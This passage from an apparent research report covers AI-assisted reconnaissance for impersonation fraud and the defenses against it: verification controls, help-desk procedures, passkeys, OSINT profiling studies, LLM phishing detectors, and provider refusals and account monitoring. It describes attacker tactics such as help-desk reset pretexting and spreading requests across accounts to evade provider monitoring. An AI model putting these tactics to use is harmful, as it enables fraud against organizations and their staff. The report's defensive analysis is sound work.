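
Researchers should publish the precision and recall for each kind of knowledge, the hours each group spent, the number of companies and the rate of refusals. They should also name the model version and describe its tools in general terms. An uplift figure alone would be hard to interpret. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* found that leading AI organizations define "uplift" in contradictory ways, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions. Readers can calculate whichever ratio they need from the underlying counts.

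An attacker could directly use the instructions and software that produced the best reconstruction. Lermen and colleagues withheld their agent, prompts, code and processed data for this reason. Amouyal and colleagues released everything, judging that the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers could use LEGION to practice evading AI investigators. A reconstruction agent helps defenders less than LEGION does, because an organization can learn from the results alone what it is exposing.

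A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scoring rules and one sample company with its answer key, and keep the other test companies secret. That would let outsiders check the method and stop future models from learning the secret companies' answers in training.

The hardest decision is whether to publish findings about which traces reveal the most, since they would help organizations decide what to remove but also help attackers decide where to look. General findings are probably worth publishing, such as that job advertisements reveal more vocabulary than annual reports, if that proved true. Detailed findings about a real organization should go only to that organization.

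Secrecy makes it easier to report results selectively. A developer that had tested Harrow Pumps could report the 1.1-fold gain in recall and leave out the ninefold gain in speed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep a restricted register where researchers record their plans before collecting data and independent experts review the methods. The reviewers could then see which measures the developer had promised to report, without the public seeing how to carry out the reconstruction.

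## Defenses for organizations and AI providers

An organization cannot stop outsiders from learning who its finance director is, so it should never treat knowledge of a name, an abbreviation or the layout of a form as proof of identity when approving a request. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers*, part of an earlier edition of the US government's login rules, applies this reasoning to security questions, such as the name of someone's high school. NIST withdrew these questions as a way of logging in, partly because the answers are often "private but not secret". The same is true of organizational insider knowledge, since colleagues, former employees and suppliers all have some of it.

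Four controls put the principle into practice. Each interrupts a pretext at a different point:

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band verification | The recipient acting on a request that the supposed sender never made | An attacker who also controls the second channel |
| Two-person approval | One deceived employee sending money | A second approver who trusts the first |
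| Help-desk identity checks | A caller taking over an employee's account through a reset | Requests to other departments |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | A fake login page collecting a usable login | Payments, and resets by a deceived help desk |

### Confirming requests and payments

Out-of-band verification means confirming a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply. Suppose Harrow Pumps, the invented company with the new plant, gets an email in the building contractor's name asking it to pay into a different bank account. The clerk calls the number in the signed contract to ask whether the contractor sent the request. This check works equally well however accurate the impostor's details about the plant, invoice format and finance director are, because the real contractor can say that it didn't send the email.

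Calling back to verify a request fails if the clerk uses a number given in the email, or if the attacker controls the real channel. For example, a reply to a hijacked mailbox goes to the attacker. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI and partner agencies, updated in July 2025, describes how the criminal group of that name persuaded phone companies to transfer employees' numbers to its own SIM cards. A familiar voice is also weak evidence, and current US login rules forbid using voice comparison to identify people.

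In a May 1 alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) recommends out-of-band verification for identity-related requests that arrive by phone or messaging app. In login rules, the same term usually means sending a code to someone's phone, which does not check whether a payment request is genuine.

With two-person approval, one employee prepares a payment and another must release it. If an impostor has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of them, and they judge the request independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1 percent. If the second person signs whatever the first has prepared, the chance stays at 10 percent. The second approver should look at the original request and the contract, not at a colleague's summary. An attacker can use a reconstructed organization chart to find both approvers, but then more of the chart has to be right, and a second person has the chance to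 report the request.

### Identity checks at the help desk

A help desk can undo other protections, because its job includes letting in people who cannot log in. According to the FBI, Scattered Spider often makes several calls to obtain a reset. The callers find out what information the help desk requires, collect it for a particular employee, and then pose as that employee to get a new password or have the login device changed. They find people's roles and personal details on business websites and social media, in leaked databases, and through commercial services.

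The attackers thus learned about people from public sources and learned the reset procedure through phone calls. Winkler and Dealy's testers divided the work in much the same way in the 1990s. If a model could infer the procedure from public sources, attackers could skip their riskiest calls. But a well-designed procedure should remain safe even when everyone knows how it works.

*Attack on the helpdesk*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organizations to set clear criteria for what staff need before they reset a password. The criteria should cover callers who cannot verify themselves. Otherwise the helpdesk agent has to improvise while the caller claims to be in a hurry, mentions an angry boss or, in one tactic the center describes, plays the sound of a crying baby. The agent could call the employee's manager on the number in the internal directory or ask the employee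 to come to the office. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends enhanced verification and approval for such resets. Requiring a second person's approval would prevent a single agent from granting one under pressure.

Some attackers may not need much of a pretext. Assured (2025) reported that Clorox was suing Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million. Clorox alleges that the attackers simply called and asked for login details, and that the help desk handed them over. If that is accurate, hiding the names of Clorox's managers would have made no difference.

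### Sign-in that does not rely on vigilance

The current US government rules are those of Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*. One chapter, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, defines phishing resistance as the ability of a login method to keep secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Security keys and passkeys (login secrets stored on a device) can do this by tying each login to a web address:

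1. When an employee registers, the device creates a secret for the address of the real login page.
2. At each login, the device gives an answer that is valid only for the address to which the browser is connected.
3. On a fake page the address is different, so the attacker gets nothing that works on the real one.

One-time codes lack this protection. A deceived employee can type the code into a fake page, and the attacker can pass it to the real page before it expires. NIST therefore does not count any method that requires typing a code as phishing-resistant. It also no longer accepts phone prompts that only ask the user to approve a login, because attackers can send them repeatedly until a tired employee agrees.

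The Canadian and American agencies both recommend phishing-resistant sign-in. It would have reduced the harm in the American university test, where about 10 percent of recipients entered data after GPT-4's messages in a supervisor's name. The messages would have been just as convincing, but an attacker could not have signed in with a password alone. This kind of sign-in does not stop false invoices, and an attacker can still persuade a help desk to register their device. It also doesn't remove the need to guard against attacks that use no fake login page. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes callers who persuade employees to authorize a malicious app and thieves who steal stored access tokens from a supplier.

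### What an organization can stop publishing

Organizations can also reduce the amount of public information that attackers can use. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting public information by whether it is useful to its owner, an attacker, both or neither, and first removing what helps only the attacker. They made this suggestion for individuals, but the same test works for a company.

Much of the information that reveals an organization's structure has to stay public. Listed companies must name their senior officers, many countries publish the names of private companies' directors, and public bodies must disclose many of their tenders and contracts. A job advertisement has to describe the work and the skills it requires. Salespeople want customers to find them, and citizens have a legitimate interest in knowing which official is responsible for a decision.

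Organizations can often leave out the details around these facts. Harrow Pumps could advertise for an accounts clerk without saying that its finance software will change in April, and could withhold the hiring manager's name until the interview. It doesn't need to publish its payments staff's direct phone numbers, its internal purchase form or a full organization chart. Since a fraudster could combine the advertisement with the press release about the plant, someone should review such items together before publication. Harrow can't edit its building contractor's website, but a confidentiality clause in the contract could restrict what the contractor publishes there.

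Employees' own profiles are harder to control. According to Casoria and Romano, accounts on LinkedIn, Instagram, X and TikTok are public by default, while Facebook shows content to friends by default. An employer can ask staff not to describe their payment authority online, but it can hardly forbid them to have a professional profile, which they may need to find their next job.

Removing published information works poorly once copies exist. Casoria and Romano list recovering archived pages and deleted posts among the normal methods of social media research, and all 13 security professionals on their expert panel rated it as relevant. Platforms prohibit automated copying in their terms of service, but Casoria and Romano cite several US rulings, including *Meta v. Bright Data*, for the view that these terms do not bind someone who copies public pages without logging in. A language model may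 also have learned the information in training, and the organization cannot remove it from the model.

Removing information still has some value because old copies go out of date. Over time, more of the people listed on an archived staff page from 2024 will have left, and an impostor who relies on it may name the wrong manager. Withholding information therefore helps most with facts that change often, such as who is on the payments team. It does little for lasting facts such as the founder's name, which the organization should assume attackers know.

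### Measuring exposure with Social-HUMINT

An organization needs to know what others can find before it can decide what to remove. Social-HUMINT (Casoria and Romano, 2026) is a framework for measuring how much a person's social media reveals. It lists 38 research capabilities, from planning and collection to analysis and reporting. A panel of 13 experts agreed almost perfectly on which phase of research each belonged to (0.92 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). They were less sure of some entries, and only three considered collecting tips from the public relevant.

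Casoria and Romano then built a system that covers part of the framework and tested it on 14 consenting security professionals. It read their LinkedIn and Facebook pages, extracted facts, and inferred traits that they had not stated. The participants checked the results:

- The system extracted 711 correct facts and 15 wrong ones, and missed 25. Twenty of the 25 came from the participant with the most material online.
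- An older program that recognizes names, places and dates found 536 of the 736 true facts, but mixed them with 4,930 wrong ones.
- Participants rated the inferences about their level of access within their organization at 4.57 out of 5, slightly below the 4.73 average for all inferences.

A further test measured whether the profiles could help someone tailor an approach. Participants ranked four options in each of 12 questions about their career, communication style and interests, and the system predicted their rankings. It got the first choice right about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did best on communication style and worst on interests. Nobody tried to deceive the participants, so the test doesn't show whether a message based on these predictions would work.

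Each profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost about 16 cents. Harrow Pumps could profile all 300 employees one at a time in about 42 hours for roughly $48. The accuracy might be lower than in the study, because the 14 participants came from the researchers' professional network and all had active profiles on both sites. Four participants complained of outdated content.

Each profile also describes only one person. To measure its exposure as an organization, Harrow Pumps would have to let a model combine the profiles with other public information about the company, then compare the result with its real reporting lines, which it already knows and outside researchers don't. It would need its employees' agreement, and it should delete the profiles afterwards because a set of 300 would be valuable to an attacker.

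Casoria and Romano suggest future work on decoys, such as a profile that a company creates for an employee who does not exist. Real colleagues would have no reason to write to this person, so a message would be a sign that somebody was researching the staff. But recruiters and salespeople would also write, and Casoria and Romano have not tested the idea.

### Models that examine suspicious email

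Defenders can research the sender of an email much as attackers research their targets. *A Defensive Mirroring Framework for Explainable Detection of AI-Enabled Spear Phishing*, by Stavrakas, Crichigno and Hikmet, describes such a system from the University of South Carolina. A language model looks for eight persuasion tactics, such as urgency and appeals to authority. Other software extracts the links, sender details and attachments and looks them up in public sources, which can show, for example, that a web address is only days old. A model then uses these results to produce a verdict, the email's likely goal and a short explanation.

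The researchers tested the system with people from nonprofit organizations in South Carolina. Participants sorted real emails from a large university, half of which were phishing. The researchers had removed personal information from the emails. One group saw only the emails, another also saw the public-source findings, and a third saw the model's verdict and explanation.

| Help provided | People | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails flagged | Overall accuracy |
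|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50.3% | 49.7% | About 51% |
| Public-source findings | 70 | 73.7% | 20.3% | About 77% |
| Model's verdict and explanation | 67 | 99.1% | 2.9% | About 98% |

Stavrakas and colleagues conclude that the public-source findings alone bring only modest gains, but those gains account for 26 of the 47 points between no help and full help. The paper also gives two different values, 2.5 and 4.3, for how well the third group could tell the two kinds of email apart, on a measure where 0 means guessing. The rates in the table imply about 4.3, though either value is a large improvement.

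The cause of the improvement is less clear. A participant could score 98 percent without reading the explanation, by agreeing with a verdict that was nearly always right. Testing a group that saw only the verdict would have shown whether the explanation helped. The participants without help also did no better than chance, perhaps because they were outsiders. A university employee would know whether a department exists or whether payroll ever sends such requests, and might have needed the system less.

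Half of the emails in the test were phishing, but the share in a real inbox is far smaller. If 10 of 10,000 emails were phishing, staff with the third group's rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 290 legitimate emails, so only about one flagged email in 30 would be phishing. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quick phone call, but not if it deletes the email.

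Heiding and colleagues tested whether models could detect phishing on their own. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were. With a suspicion cutoff of 50 percent, Claude caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email written by a model or an expert, and the ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails. GPT-4o flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails and caught only 15 percent of the AI-written emails from the 101-person test.

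Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if Claude wrongly flagged 15 percent of such emails, it would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 18. Most of the phishing emails also came from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than emails from many different attackers would be. Current models may do much better. Checking 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, which most companies could afford.

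The detectors in both studies had clues about the sender. Claude often mentioned the sender's address when it explained its suspicion, and much of the South Carolina system's research concerns web addresses and servers. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would pass these checks. A detector would have to notice that the request itself was unusual, for instance because this manager never asks for payments by email. An organization could give its detector that knowledge, which an outside attacker would have to guess.

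### What training can and cannot do

Official guidance still recommends training, but the evidence that it works is weak. Heiding and colleagues cite two large field studies from 2025, by Ho and others and by Rozema and Davis, that both found small effects. Earlier research gives several likely reasons: staff pay little attention, sessions are rare or irrelevant to their work, people forget what they learned, and the examples go out of date.

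As with personalization, a small change in the click rate matters little when an attacker can try many people. If training lowers the chance of a click from 10 to 8 percent, the chance that at least one of 50 employees clicks falls only from 99.5 to 98.5 percent. For a finance team of three, it falls from 27 to 22 percent, a more useful reduction but hardly enough to rely on.

Heiding and colleagues propose tailoring the training to each person, using the kind of profile an attacker would compile. This might make the lessons more relevant, but the researchers have not tested the idea, and the employer would have to hold a file on each employee's weaknesses.

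Simulated phishing tests measure whether people can recognize a deceptive email. Training can instead teach a procedure that works even when people don't recognize the deception. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants staff to know that genuine IT employees should not ask for passwords or login codes, a rule they can follow without judging the caller's voice or vocabulary. NCSC New Zealand recommends training help-desk staff on their procedures several times a year. The click results from phishing tests do not show whether such training works. A company could find out by counting how often staff call back before they change a supplier's bank details. It would also have to support an employee who delays a real request from the chief executive while checking it, since staff will soon stop checking if they get into trouble for it.

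### What AI providers can do

AI providers can act earlier than the target, while an attacker is still preparing. Their most direct tool is refusal, but a fraudster and a steel supplier could both ask, "Who runs purchasing at Harrow Pumps?" Routinely refusing such questions would burden lawful users and prevent Harrow Pumps from checking its own exposure.

Refusals make more sense once the user's purpose is visible. If a user asks for the finance director's name and then for a message in that name telling a clerk to change a supplier's bank details and keep it confidential, few innocent explanations remain. A model that considers the whole conversation can refuse at that point. The attacker can still write the message by hand or start a new conversation elsewhere, so refusing protects best against people who are careless or depend on the model for the writing.

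Account monitoring can connect requests that a model handles separately. Researching payments staff at many unrelated companies and then writing messages in their managers' names is much stronger evidence of pretexting than either activity alone. A recruitment agency might do similar research, so a provider could have a person review the account, ask the customer about the work or limit the volume of requests before banning anyone. This monitoring requires the provider to keep and analyze conversations, which somewhat reduces honest customers' privacy, and attackers can spread their requests over several accounts to avoid detection.

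Providers can compensate for some of this by sharing what they find. An attacker who loses an account with one company can open another elsewhere, unless the companies exchange details such as the web addresses and email accounts used in the attack. Providers can also warn the target. MITRE ATT&CK describes this kind of research as hard for the target to detect, so a provider's warning may be the only early sign. Harrow Pumps could respond by confirming every change of bank details in person for a few weeks. Targets would soon ignore warnings based only on someone's curiosity about a company, and such warnings would also reveal what customers had asked. A provider should probably wait for evidence of deception, such as a drafted message in an employee's name.

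An organization that receives a convincing false request could also send it to AI providers, which could search for the account that produced it. The providers might then see what the attacker asked about the organization, what the model answered, and which answers ended up in the message. The organization could tell them which details were right. This would stop some attackers and give researchers real cases in which to compare a reconstruction with the truth and with the outcome of the fraud.
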